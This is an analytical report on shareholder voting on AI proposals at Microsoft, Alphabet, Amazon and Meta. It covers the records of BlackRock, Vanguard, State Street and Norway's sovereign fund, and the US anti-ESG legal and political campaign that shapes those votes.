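In 2025 the mining company Rio Tinto asked shareholders to approve its climate plan. Vanguard abstained because, as a passive investor, it does not give opinions on strategy. It might well abstain too if an AI developer asked shareholders to vote on its safety plans, such as a plan to delay a model.

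In 2026 the oil company BP asked its shareholders to cancel two earlier resolutions that required climate disclosures. The request won about 47 percent of the vote, short of the 75 percent it needed. BlackRock abstained because it was unclear what BP would disclose afterwards. BlackRock may therefore be reluctant to help a company drop a disclosure requirement, even one it would have opposed introducing.

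### Support for environmental and social proposals since 2021

Asset managers' falling support for AI proposals is part of a much wider decline in support for environmental and social proposals. Average support for the more popular of these proposals peaked at 53 percent in the 2021 proxy year and fell to 44 percent in 2022, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *How Have the Top U.S. Asset Managers Voted in 2022?* (2023).

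The table shows percentage support for US environmental and social proposals more generally, for proxy years ending in June. Stewart (2026) calculated the 2023 to 2025 figures, which cover large and medium-sized companies, in *US Proxy-Voting Trends*. The 2022 figures come from BusinessGreen and The Standard's *Vanguard joins BlackRock cuts support for shareholder items on climate social issues*. The 2026 figure is based on BlackRock's own counts.

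| Proxy year | BlackRock | State Street | Vanguard | All shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Under 25 | | 12 | |
| 2023 | 5.0 | 19.0 | 2.2 | 18.8 |
| 2024 | 2.7 | 9.2 | 0 | 15.2 |
| 2025 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 0 | 11.6 |
| 2026 | 0.5 or less | | | |

BlackRock supported one of the 318 environmental and social proposals it voted on worldwide in the 2026 proxy year. According to *ESG Shareholder Resolutions* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024), State Street made its sharpest cut in support in 2024 and had not explained it by that October.

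Vanguard attributed its 2023 decline in support for environmental and social proposals to better company disclosure and a rise in the number of proposals, from 290 to 359. ESG Post's *Vanguard declines to back environmental and social proposals for second year running* (2025) reported that the number fell from 400 in the 2024 season to 261 in 2025, yet Vanguard still supported none. The number of proposals therefore can't be the main reason for its low support.

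BlackRock opposed 317 proposals in 2026, just over half of them because the target company already had a process for managing the risk. An AI developer that publishes a safety framework could expect BlackRock to oppose a proposal on catastrophic risk for the same reason, regardless of the framework's quality.

Other US managers followed the largest ones in reducing their support for shareholder proposals. According to Morningstar figures in *Sustainability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), average support among 20 US managers for significant proposals, those backed by at least 30 percent of independent votes, fell by 11 points over three years to 31 percent. The ten largest made their deepest cuts in 2024 and the next ten in 2025. Support among 18 European firms fell by only 3 points, to 91 percent.

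### Their recorded votes on AI

Stewart and Meng examined how managers voted on 15 AI proposals at US companies between December 2023 and March 2025. Vanguard and State Street supported none of the ones they voted on, and BlackRock supported one. The table gives BlackRock's position on six proposals from 2024.

| Company and subject | BlackRock's vote | Its published reason |
|---|---|---|
| Apple: use of AI and ethical guidelines | Against | Policies already in place or improving |
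| Amazon: new board committee on AI | Against | Policies already in place or improving |
| Chipotle: effects of automation on workers | Against | Unclear, too prescriptive, too constraining or not a matter for shareholders |
| Meta: misinformation from generative AI | Against | Disclosure already sufficient or improving |
| Meta: human rights effects of AI-driven advertising | Against | Disclosure already sufficient or improving |
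| Alphabet: human rights effects of AI-driven advertising | For | Could speed up progress on material social issues |

The two advertising proposals were for nearly the same independent assessment, at meetings nine days apart. BlackRock may have thought Meta disclosed more than Alphabet, but it didn't say so in its one-sentence reasons.

The managers' overall totals also reveal something about later votes. Vanguard supported no environmental or social proposal at a US company in 2025, so it presumably opposed the proposal at Microsoft that December on customers' misuse of AI, which ISS had backed. BlackRock's single vote in favour in the 2026 proxy year means that its index team supported at most one of the AI proposals at Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta that it classed as environmental or social. (It counts changes to committee charters, such as the one proposed at Alphabet, as governance.)

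These three managers are atypical. In Stewart and Meng's study, 20 US managers supported 30 percent of the AI proposals on average, and 15 European managers supported 77 percent. The US managers Fidelity, MFS and Principal each backed more than 70 percent, even though Fidelity backed only 12.5 percent of environmental and social proposals in the 2025 proxy year. Stewart and Meng found no manager that justified voting against a proposal by calling AI immaterial.

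When the largest managers oppose a proposal, the overall result can understate its support among other shareholders. Vanguard, BlackRock and Berkshire Hathaway together held about a fifth of Apple when the AFL-CIO's proposal won 37.5 percent there in 2024. ESG Investor reported Stewart's view that none of the three was likely to have supported it. If all three voted against, at least 47 percent of the other votes were in favour, and more if some shareholders did not vote.

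### What ISS and Glass Lewis contribute

Proxy advisers matter most to investors who lack the staff to study each proposal. BlackRock says it uses outside research but does not follow any adviser's recommendations. Stewart, quoted in Portfolio Institutional, argues that managers' growing support for company boards shows that the managers decide independently. That is plausible for the largest firms, but it is little evidence that a small pension fund voting at thousands of companies does the same.

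Identical explanations for votes suggest that advisers still shape some decisions on AI. Allianz Global Investors, Candriam and Principal gave the same reason, word for word, for supporting the 2024 misinformation proposals at Alphabet and Meta. They may have been following an adviser's standard policy, or one of the specialised policies that advisers sell to clients with particular goals.

ISS bases its standard recommendations on accountability, stewardship, independence and transparency, according to Walsh. These principles are broad enough to justify asking for more disclosure about AI, as ISS did at Microsoft in 2025. Glass Lewis sees growing expectations that boards will define an internal framework for overseeing AI, but thinks investors still let boards decide how to organise this oversight. Neither position requires a developer to delay releasing a dangerous model.

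In October 2025 Glass Lewis, which Republican leaders had criticised for supporting ESG proposals, said it would end its standard voting recommendations (ThinkAdvisor, 2025). ISS said it would keep advising investors who wanted it to. Glass Lewis still updated its US voting policies for 2026, according to Governance Intelligence.

Clients who used to follow the Glass Lewis recommendation will have to choose a policy or make their own decisions. This could help or hurt AI proposals. Glass Lewis opposed the Microsoft proposals on misinformation in 2023 and on misuse by customers in 2025, so filers there may benefit from the end of its standard recommendation. But investors who don't have time to choose might vote with the board.

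### Why index managers might defer to companies

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argue in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019) that index managers have weak incentives to be good stewards. As UAO Research summarises their theory, the manager bears the cost of serious engagement, while the benefit goes to the whole market, including the manager's competitors.

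The manager's annual gain from improving a company is roughly:

increase in the company's value × the manager's stake × its annual fee

Vanguard held 8.36 percent of Apple in 2024. Suppose a manager with the same stake in a $3 trillion company raises the company's value by 0.1 percent. That adds $3 billion, of which the manager's clients gain about $250 million. At an annual fee of 0.05 percent, the manager earns only about $125,000 more a year. Rival index funds that hold the same shares get the same percentage gain without doing anything.

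Bebchuk and Hirst also think index fund managers have reasons to avoid confronting companies. Companies choose who runs their employees' retirement plans, and a manager that embarrasses a company could lose that company's business. A manager that appears too powerful may also provoke politicians to restrict it.

There are three main replies:

- Scale makes stewardship cheaper. A manager can develop one view on AI oversight and apply it at thousands of companies, where its large stakes give it influence.
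- Reputation matters. Pension funds and other clients may prefer a manager that takes stewardship seriously.
- Common ownership gives a manager a universal owner's reason to limit harm to its clients' other holdings.

The argument that asset managers vote on too many proposals to study each one closely is only partly convincing. BlackRock's stewardship staff of just over 60 voted on more than 154,000 proposals in the 2026 proxy year, or about 2,500 each and ten every working day. But most were routine, and 60 people could easily study 318 environmental and social proposals in depth.

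Cost is also a poor explanation for voting against a proposal, because voting for it costs no more. It better explains why index managers don't run campaigns. BlackRock and Vanguard do not file shareholder proposals or nominate directors, though BlackRock also cites legal restrictions as a reason.

The voting records give Bebchuk and Hirst some support, but an index manager's incentives evidently don't determine its votes alone. Fidelity backed more AI proposals than Geode, a separate firm that votes the shares in Fidelity's index funds. In the 2025 proxy year, Geode supported no environmental or social proposals, while Fidelity supported 12.5 percent. But Dodge & Cox, which picks stocks, backed none of the AI proposals it voted on, and Legal & General, a large British index manager, supported the proposed board committee at Amazon that BlackRock rejected.

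Weak financial incentives also can't easily explain the fall in support since 2021. Index managers were much more willing to vote for these proposals then, even though they also earned only a small share of the gains from stewardship. Fear of politicians fits the timing better, especially since the largest American managers reduced their support first. The reputation argument can explain both periods, because a manager that wants to please its clients will support these proposals when clients value them and stop when enough clients object. European managers may have continued their support because they have different clients.

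The common ownership argument is the worst at explaining how managers vote. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have been among the least willing to vote for proposals on harm to the wider economy, although the argument implies that the most diversified managers will be the keenest to limit such harm. BlackRock judges proposals by the risks to the financial performance of the company concerned, so it would have little reason to oppose a reckless AI release that profited the developer but damaged the rest of a client's portfolio.

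### Whether clients' instructions change the result

BlackRock and Vanguard both offer some clients pass-through voting, in which the client usually picks a voting policy from a list. By June 2026, clients with $923 billion in BlackRock's index equity funds and accounts were using its programme, out of $3.96 trillion eligible and $8.79 trillion in total. More than 80,000 Vanguard investors chose a policy in the 2025 season, less than 1 percent of the roughly 10 million eligible. Vanguard planned to double the number eligible in 2026.

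Programmes that let clients choose a voting policy are probably too small to change the result of a vote on an AI proposal. BlackRock held about 6.3 percent of Apple in 2024, and clients with about a tenth of its index equity assets now choose their own policy. If those clients' holdings were typical and they all supported an AI proposal, they would add votes equal to about 0.7 percent of Apple's shares, but some will have chosen policies that usually follow the board's recommendations.

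BlackRock also applies separate climate guidelines to $208 billion of index assets, in funds and accounts with explicit climate goals. Each fund's governing body or the client had to approve the use of these guidelines. An asset owner that wanted its manager to support restraint in AI could ask for something similar, but it would first have to decide how the policy should apply to a developer that delays a model and loses money.

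## The campaign against ESG investing and the fall in support

US asset managers have political as well as financial reasons not to press AI developers. Republican politicians, often from states that produce oil and gas, have spent years attacking managers that vote for environmental and social causes. Their anger stems largely from Exxon Mobil's 2021 meeting, where BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street backed some of the directors nominated by the hedge fund Engine No. 1 (Prentice and Kerber, 2026, *US SEC will not pursue charges against climate group*). The campaign that followed was mostly about climate and workforce diversity, but some of the resulting rules apply to any large investor that presses a company to change course. One of the campaign's legal theories could also apply to investors who jointly asked AI developers to slow down.

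### The Texas boycott list

In 2021 Texas passed Senate Bill 13, which bans state bodies from contracting with companies that divest from fossil fuels. An asset manager on the state's list of such companies could lose the fees it earned from managing Texas public money. Texas kept BlackRock on the list until the summer of 2025, according to *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026).

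BlackRock retreated from its climate commitments and courted Texas. In May 2026 its chief executive, Larry Fink, joined Governor Greg Abbott to announce a $30 million gift to train 12,000 Texans in electrical trades, where data centres badly need workers. In September another BlackRock executive cited an estimate that investment in US data centres could reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, and called this a "generational" opportunity for the firm.

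BlackRock therefore has money and political goodwill at stake in the growth of AI. There is no evidence that this affects its votes, and it had nearly stopped supporting environmental and social proposals before it came off the list. But it would be surprising if BlackRock led a campaign to slow AI development.

The states have kept looking for new targets. In September 2026, attorneys general from 22 states asked the SEC to examine the ESG ratings of the credit-rating firm Moody's (Smith, 2026, *ESG Reckoning*).

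### The antitrust suit over coal

In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in federal court, and two more states joined later. According to Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, the states allege that the three managers owned large stakes in competing coal companies, joined climate coalitions, and publicly promised to use their shares to reduce emissions. The managers then allegedly used votes and meetings to press the coal companies to produce less. The states say that output fell and customers paid higher prices.

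The states rely on two federal laws. Section 7 of the Clayton Act restricts acquiring and using shares in ways that reduce competition, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. The states want damages, fines and an order that could force the managers to sell shares.

In August 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead. He ruled that the states' allegations, if true, could amount to a violation, but did not find that the managers had done anything wrong. He pointed to possible signs of an agreement, including the managers' joining a climate initiative at around the same time and their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change". Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) notes that he also relied on allegations that they had voted alike on disclosure.

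If several large managers agreed to press Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta to delay their next models, they would be common owners asking competitors to produce less. A court might treat their shared fear of catastrophe as evidence of an agreement. The managers could reply that a safety test is not a limit on output, and the states would still have to prove harm to competition. One investor pressing one developer would run much less legal risk. But a developer that slows down alone may lose business to its rivals, so investors who wanted restraint would have good reason to press all the developers at once.

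Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing. Under Missouri Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), it accepted restrictions on the US shares held by the US funds it advises. For five years, it must not:

- try to direct a company's strategy or operations
- nominate directors, file shareholder proposals or solicit votes
- sell shares, or threaten to, in order to make a company act
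- belong to PRI, or to any group that advocates specific output or emissions targets

Vanguard must also open each meeting with a company by saying that it does not intend to influence strategy and that its support for directors does not depend on the company taking any action discussed in the meeting. It may still vote on and discuss how a board oversees risk and the material risks that the SEC requires companies to disclose.

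Under the settlement, Vanguard could ask Amazon's directors how they oversee the dangers of new models, but it could hardly ask them to delay one. It could hardly press a cautious developer to speed up either. Investors who want a pause can therefore expect little help from Vanguard, and a board that has already chosen to pause has less reason to fear pressure from it.

*Vanguard Settles on ESG* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that Vanguard gave up its best tools, including opposing directors to change a company's social or environmental conduct. The article also cites the law firm Ropes & Gray, which thinks the terms only match existing industry practice. Both can be right, since Vanguard had already stopped supporting environmental and social proposals. The settlement doesn't expressly forbid Vanguard from voting against directors, but a board is less likely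 to act if Vanguard can't tell it what would win back Vanguard's vote.

BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the suit. In March 2026 they asked the judge to narrow it substantially, arguing that claims based on electricity buyers were too far removed from coal, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. The states opposed this in April, and the judge does not appear to have ruled. State Street calls the suit "baseless and without merit", according to Insurance Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026).

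Texas, the leading plaintiff, may withdraw from the case. In November 2026 the state elected a new attorney general and a new governor, in what Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* calls a "historic blue shift". The other twelve states could continue without Texas.

### When talking to a company counts as seeking control

An investor that owns more than 5 percent of a listed US company has to report its stake to the SEC. If it does not intend to influence control of the company, it can file a short form, Schedule 13G. Otherwise it must file Schedule 13D, which requires much more disclosure, and keep it up to date. For an index manager with stakes above 5 percent in hundreds of companies, losing the option to file the short form would be a serious burden.

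In February 2025, SEC staff made it easier for investors to lose their eligibility to file the short-form Schedule 13G. According to Mondaq, an investor may still explain how its views on a topic could affect its votes, but if it presses managers to adopt a specific measure, it may have to file the longer Schedule 13D. Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC Staff Issues New CFIs Concerning Schedule 13G Eligibility* explains that staff were especially concerned about investors who make their support for directors conditional on a change of policy.

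A manager that owns 8 percent of a developer could thus safely say that it expects boards to oversee dangerous capabilities, but it would take a risk by saying it would vote against the chair unless the company delayed a model. The small funds and religious orders that file most AI proposals own far less than 5 percent, so the guidance restrains only the large investors, whose votes matter most.

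BlackRock and Vanguard temporarily cut back their meetings with companies. Mayer Brown's *New Schedule 13D and 13G CFIs Aim to Clarify the Impact* (2026) describes how investors and companies later began circulating agendas before meetings and adding disclaimers about their purpose. On September 2, 2026, SEC staff clarified that three kinds of discussion are unlikely to disqualify an investor from filing the short-form Schedule 13G. Cooley's *Corp Fin Issues Three “Section 13G” CFIs Further Clarifying Shareholder Engagement Processes* lists them as talks that the company starts, talks with someone who is soliciting votes, and talks to clarify what a company has said publicly. The staff gave no such assurance to investors that call a developer to demand a change.

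In October the SEC published the results of its investigation into Climate Action 100+, an investor coalition that had backed Engine No. 1 at Exxon. It brought no charges but warned that belonging to a group whose stated purpose is to influence control of a specific company could help disqualify an investor from the short form (Almazora, 2026, *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign*). BlackRock had largely stepped back from the coalition in early 2024, when State Street also left, and Vanguard never joined.

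### Proxy advisers and the duty to vote

Texas has also tried to regulate the advice that investors buy. Senate Bill 2337, passed in 2025, covers recommendations on companies based or incorporated in the state. An adviser must make detailed disclosures if its advice rests even partly on nonfinancial factors or departs from management's recommendation. If the advice draws on ESG, the adviser must state that the advice puts other goals ahead of shareholders' financial interests, according to Pillsbury. The company concerned, its shareholders, the adviser's clients and the attorney general can sue over a breach (Law360, 2025). *Texas law targeting climate guidance blocked for now* (Hiar, 2025) reports penalties of up to $10,000.

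Among the AI developers, the law would most obviously cover SpaceX, where Elon Musk controls the vote anyway. At other companies, it could discourage advisers from recommending proposals that mention "public welfare", as several AI proposals have. An adviser that recommended one might have to tell clients that its advice would cost them money, even if it believed the opposite.

ISS and Glass Lewis sued to block Texas' proxy advisor law. The Texas Attorney General's *Defendant’s Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) defends the law as consumer protection in a market that two firms dominate. Glass Lewis' complaint, *Glass, Lewis & Co. v. Paxton* (2025), argues that the law interferes with interstate commerce and with federal pension law, which requires trustees to consider all relevant facts. A judge blocked enforcement against both firms in August 2025 and set a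 trial for early February 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Court Blocks Enforcement of New Texas Proxy Advisor Law* (2025). The case was still pending on February 2, when Bloomberg Law published *Texas’ New Proxy Advisor Law Regulates Speech, Not Securities* (2026), and there seems to have been no final ruling since.

The federal government also joined the campaign. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisers. The next month, a senior SEC official questioned whether a manager that routinely follows an adviser's standard recommendations meets its duty to clients.

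On December 2, 2026, the SEC went further and told managers of index funds that they did not have to vote at all. Its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* allows a manager and its client to agree that the manager will not vote, will always abstain, or will vote only on certain matters. It cites research estimating that about 3 percent of company meetings would fall short of a quorum if index funds did not take part. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the guidance also approves mirror voting, in which a fund splits its votes in the same proportions as other shareholders.

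Reported support for AI proposals could rise if index managers stopped voting. Suppose a proposal wins 20 percent of the vote, and index managers that oppose it cast another 20 percent. Without those managers' votes, the same supporters make up 20 of the remaining 80 percent, or 25 percent. Mirror voting gives the same result. But index managers also tend to back the existing board, so a board that had delayed releasing a model would lose some of its most dependable supporters. Active investors, who care more about the next few quarters, would have a larger say in whether its directors kept their seats.

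### Shareholder proposals across the market in 2026

The campaign coincided with a general fall in shareholder proposals. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and Walsh, 2026) compares 2025 with the 2026 season up to early June, when some votes were still pending.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals submitted | 951 | About 789 |
| Share of voted proposals that won a majority | 14 percent | About 7 percent |
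| Environmental proposals | 138 | 97 |
| Proposals related to AI | 18 | 20 |

The apparently steep fall in majorities is weak evidence about support for technology proposals. The lawyers' own counts show a smaller drop, from 68 of 570 proposals (12 percent) in 2025 to 36 of 425 (8 percent) in 2026, and much of it comes from a change in the mix of subjects. Proposals to abolish supermajority rules, which require more than a simple majority for some decisions, won 22 majorities in 2025 and only 5 in 2026, when far fewer came to a vote. They account for 17 of the 32 lost majorities. Proposals for an independent board chair rose from 31 to 98, and all of them failed in 2026. No environmental proposal won a majority in either year.

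Anti-ESG proposals made up about 20 percent of those voted on in 2026. None passed, and average support was about 1.2 percent. Some of these concerned AI, but proposals on AI training data from the NLPC, a conservative group, won more than 10 percent at both Alphabet and Meta that season.

### Why support fell

Anti-ESG proposals may have lowered average support. If ordinary proposals win 18 percent and anti-ESG ones 1.2 percent, then raising the anti-ESG share from a fifth to two-fifths cuts the average from 14.6 to 11.3 percent. Anti-ESG proposals have also lowered average support for AI proposals, but not enough to explain its fall. At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, that average fell from about 15 percent in 2024 to 8.5 percent in 2026, and it would still have fallen to about 9 percent without the two least popular proposals from conservative filers.

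Strong returns from AI shares may also have reduced support, because investors who are making a lot of money may not want to challenge the company. If so, support should have fallen fastest for AI proposals, but Mishra found that through mid-2025 it had mostly fallen less than support for environmental and social proposals in general. His figures end before Microsoft's December 2025 meeting, where support for the NLPC's proposal fell by more than half, so returns may have mattered more later. But AI returns can't explain why support for proposals at companies with no connection to AI had been falling since 2022.

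Some investors attribute the fall in support to the proposals themselves. The pensions publication IPE reported that Norway's sovereign fund backed 34 percent of sustainability proposals in 2024 and 23 percent in 2025, and that the fund said many of the 2025 proposals were misdirected or immaterial. This explanation is more credible from the fund than from BlackRock because the fund answers to Norway and is less exposed to political pressure from Texas.

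But support also fell for requests that hardly changed. Nearly all the proposals on political spending ask for the same disclosure in almost the same words. Six of the 16 that went to a vote in 2025 passed, according to Zepralka and colleagues, while all 14 failed in 2026. More demanding wording can't explain the drop, but better disclosure by companies might, especially if filers had already persuaded those with the worst records and moved on to others.

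Comparing US and European managers helps most to explain the fall in support, because they vote on the same proposals at the same companies, read the same disclosures and can earn the same returns on the shares. Yet in Morningstar's figures, US managers cut their support for the more popular proposals much more sharply than European managers did. Weaker proposals, better disclosure and high returns should have reduced support by similar amounts in both groups. The two groups face different political pressure, but they also have different clients and work under different laws.

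The comparison covers only the more popular proposals, so it leaves out most of the weak ones. Worse proposals probably explain part of the fall in average support overall, while politics probably explains most of the gap between American and European managers on the stronger proposals.

The timing of the fall in support is consistent with political pressure as a cause, but some parts of the campaign came too late to have started it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights found that BlackRock's support for environmental and social proposals fell from more than 40 percent in 2021 to less than 2 percent in 2025. Most of that fall came before Texas sued in November 2024 and the SEC issued guidance in February 2025. But asset managers were already nervous by then. According to Almazora, a Republican-led congressional committee reported in 2024 that BlackRock and State Street had hesitated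 to join Climate Action 100+ partly because of antitrust concerns.

The collapse in support at Microsoft is harder to attribute to pressure on the three largest managers. They almost certainly opposed the NLPC's proposal in 2024 as well, so they had few votes to withdraw. Other investors, who were not defendants in the coal suit, must have changed their minds. They may have feared becoming the next targets, followed an adviser, or decided that Microsoft had disclosed enough. Their published reasons for the two votes would help distinguish these explanations. So would a recovery in support among American managers if the political pressure eased while proposals and disclosure stayed much the same.

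### The case against ESG investing

The critics' best arguments do not depend on the coal suit. If a pension manager gives up returns to cut emissions or slow down AI, a retired teacher who needs her pension pays for a cause she may not share. The states also allege that BlackRock told investors in its ordinary funds that it would serve only shareholder value, then used those funds' shares to pursue its climate goals. If so, those investors have a legitimate complaint whatever they think of climate policy.

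Critics also object that asset managers are unelected. If a legislature declines to limit emissions, they argue, a few voting teams in New York and Boston should not impose a limit through company boards. This argument is especially strong for AI. How quickly a country should develop such a powerful technology is a political question, and the AI company employees who wanted a slowdown in 2026 asked the government for one.

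Defenders of ESG investing reply that many of these risks are financial. A catastrophe caused by one developer would hurt a fund that owns the whole market, so asking about the danger can serve the retired teacher's interests. Always voting with the board is not neutral either, because the manager is still deciding for clients without asking them. Texas's boycott law is open to a similar objection, since it makes public bodies reject managers over their energy policies rather than their fees or returns.

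The critics' accountability argument is strong against a manager that tries to force a pause on its own authority, but much weaker against a vote for a report, which leaves the decision with the board. Managers that lack a mandate could ask their clients for one. Vanguard's settlement moves partly in that direction. By June 2027, the firm must try to offer a choice of voting policies in funds that hold at least half of the covered assets, and one option must be to follow management.

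Conservatives disagree about how much power shareholders should have. The SEC's Republican commissioners want to abolish Rule 14a-8, while the NLPC uses it to question AI developers and got Microsoft to promise to preserve shareholders' right to file proposals.

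## Sovereign and public pension funds: Norway's fund and others

Norway's sovereign fund is less exposed to American politics than BlackRock or Vanguard, so it ought to be freer to press American AI developers. It has published a detailed view of how companies should handle AI, and it votes for some proposals that the big index managers reject. But it has well over $100 billion invested in these developers. In November 2025 Norway suspended the fund's ethical rules, largely because ministers feared the fund might have to sell its technology shares.

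### Size, mandate and holdings

The fund, officially the Government Pension Fund Global, invests Norway's oil and gas wealth abroad. It was worth about $2.1 trillion in late 2025 and contributes about a quarter of the country's annual budget, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules* (2025). The finance ministry sets the fund's mandate and the index it follows. Norges Bank, the central bank, runs the fund through Norges Bank Investment Management, whose chief executive is Nicolai Tangen.

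The fund's mandate is to earn the highest possible return at acceptable risk. A developer that delayed a model would therefore have to convince the fund that the delay protected the fund's long-term returns. The fund may be easier to convince than most investors because it can tolerate some bad years. In 2025 Norges Bank Investment Management opposed compulsory quarterly reporting, arguing that pressure to meet earnings guidance can lead managers to think short-term.

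At the end of 2025 the fund held $50.7 billion of Microsoft shares, $32.9 billion of Amazon, $30.5 billion of Alphabet's Class A shares and $22.2 billion of Meta, according to *NORGES BANK*, from the data service Equibles. Each holding is a small part of the company. Fouche and Adomaitis, reporting for Reuters, put the fund's stake in Microsoft at 1.35 percent in mid-2025. Its Alphabet shares carry only about 0.7 percent of the votes, because the founders have extra votes. The gap between ownership and votes is wider at SpaceX, where the fund owned 0.05 percent of the company and had 0.01 percent of the votes in June 2026, according to Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026).

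The fund tries to make up for this by publishing its votes five days before each meeting, in case other investors want to follow. It is working with researchers in Lausanne to find out whether publishing early changes results.

### What the fund asks of AI developers

In 2023 Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, the fund's chief executive and its chief governance and compliance officer, set out what they expected of companies that develop or use AI. They foresaw "severe and uncharted risks" as well as great opportunities, and thought that developers bore a particular responsibility. Their main requests were:

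- The board should be accountable for AI, have enough expertise for the risks the company runs, and weigh competitive deployment against the danger to people and society.
- The company should be able to explain how it designed, trained and tested a system and how the system aligns with human values. It should give auditors or regulators enough information to check.
- The company should study a system's limitations and what would happen if it failed, and should ensure effective human oversight and control.
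- Systems that could pose particularly severe risks should face additional controls, in development as well as in deployment.
- Independent parties should verify the systems and the company's risk management, and audit them regularly.

They also supported "comprehensive and cohesive regulation of AI", arguing that a diversified investor would benefit from clear safety standards and from certainty about who is liable for harm. They noted that many experts and companies favoured an international oversight body.

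The request for additional controls comes closest to asking for restraint. Because it covers development, a company could not satisfy it just by adding a filter to a finished product. But Tangen and Smith Ihenacho did not define a severe risk or describe the controls. The harms they named were misinformation, manipulation, discrimination and loss of privacy, not catastrophe. They set no threshold at which a developer should delay or stop a model, so a company could meet all their requests and still release a dangerous model on schedule. They also did not say what the fund would do if a developer ignored the requests.

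An investor with about 1 percent of a company's shares would understandably not write its own technical limits. It could instead have asked developers to publish their own limits and have an outsider check compliance. That would have suited the rest of the document, which relies heavily on disclosure and verification.

The fund has also done little in public to bring about the regulation it wants. It does not lobby or engage with members of parliament or foreign governments. It responded to 34 public consultations in 2025, but it lists their subjects as corporate reporting, governance, shareholder rights, and climate and nature.

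### What it discusses with companies

It is hard to tell how often the fund raises these expectations with developers. In 2025 it held 3,198 meetings with 1,341 companies. Norges Bank Investment Management sorts the governance and sustainability topics discussed into 21 categories, none of which is AI. Capital management came up at 863 meetings, climate change at 422, human rights at 84 and data privacy at 16. Some talks about AI are probably counted under human rights or in the "other" categories. Portfolio managers almost certainly also discuss AI often with technology companies, but presumably more as a source of profit than as a danger.

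The fund has tried to measure whether its talks with companies about climate are effective. Of 59 companies it had pressed to adopt net-zero targets, 17 percent had set a science-based one, a higher rate than among similar companies it had not approached. The fund acknowledges that companies set targets for many reasons. It could count the companies that complied because its request was specific, but nothing in its AI expectations is as easy to count.

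The fund also uses language models to screen every company on the day it enters the share portfolio, and says they have several times helped it sell a risky holding before the market reacted. In his foreword to the 2025 report, Tangen discusses AI only as a tool that improves the fund's own decisions.

### How it votes on AI

The fund's votes are a better guide to its priorities, because it publishes a reason whenever it opposes a board or rejects a sustainability proposal. The table covers 20 of its votes on proposals about AI or technology's effects on human rights.

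| Subject | Microsoft 2024 | Microsoft 2025 | Amazon 2025 | Alphabet 2026 | Meta 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data used to train AI | Against | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Misinformation from generative AI | For | | | For | |
| Operations in countries with poor human rights records | For | For | | | |
| Governments' or other customers' use of AI and cloud services | | Against | | For | |
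| Human rights due diligence | | | | | For |
| Board oversight of AI | | | Against | Against | |
| Climate goals and data centres | | | Against | Against | |
| AI tools for oil and gas companies | Against | Against | | | |
| Censorship in generative AI | | Against | | | |
| Water use and AI | | | | Against | |

The fund supported six of the 20 proposals, or 30 percent. That matches the average for US managers in Stewart and Meng's study of earlier AI proposals and is far below the European average. The comparison is rough because the two sets of proposals differ, but the fund clearly does not support AI proposals reliably.

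Norges Bank Investment Management has been most consistent on training data, where it opposed all five proposals. It voted against the 2024 version of the Microsoft proposal, which won 36 percent, so it was not among the investors who stopped supporting that proposal a year later. It said the company did not appear to have significant gaps in how it managed or reported the risk. In 2026 it also declined to support the proposal at Meta.

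The fund has been more willing to support proposals on misinformation, including Vancity's request that Alphabet hire an outside assessor. That vote is consistent with the 2023 call for independent verification. The fund's votes on board oversight are less consistent with the 2023 expectations, which put accountable boards first. Norges Bank Investment Management opposed an outside assessment of whether Amazon's board could oversee AI's risks to human rights, and it opposed making Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI. It saw no significant gaps in either case. Alphabet had recently deleted human rights from the audit committee's charter, so the fund's standard for an accountable board can't be very demanding.

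The fund's votes on proposals about customers are the hardest to reconcile. At Microsoft in December 2025, Norges Bank Investment Management supported a report on operating in countries with poor human rights records but opposed the religious investors' proposal on customers' misuse. The fund may have taken Microsoft's decision to cut off some services to Israel's defence ministry as a sign that the company's checks worked. Six months later the fund backed a similar request at Alphabet. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 40 investors had joined that campaign. In 2026 the fund also supported human rights proposals at Palantir (Norges Bank Investment Management) and Meta (The Next Web, *Norway's $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann's reappointment*).

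The fund takes its published reasons from a handful of standard paragraphs, so they don't fully explain its votes. It rejected the Microsoft proposal on AI for oil and gas companies in 2024, saying the subject was not material, and again in 2025, saying the company had no significant gaps. Something in the fund's assessment had changed, but the standard wording makes it impossible to know what.

Those paragraphs suggest how the fund might vote on catastrophic risk. It will consider a "well-founded" request for reasonable disclosure if a company's own reporting falls short, so it might support a proposal for a report on severe risks. It will not support a proposal that appears to impose a strategy, so it would almost certainly not support one calling for a pause.

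At these meetings, the fund did not vote against any director over AI. It opposed Microsoft's Satya Nadella in both years because he is both chairman and chief executive, and it withheld its vote from Meta's John Elkann over the demands on his time. It supported Page, Brin and Zuckerberg. Across its portfolio in 2025, it voted against at least one director at 35 companies over sustainability risks, and only seven of those cases concerned social rather than environmental risks.

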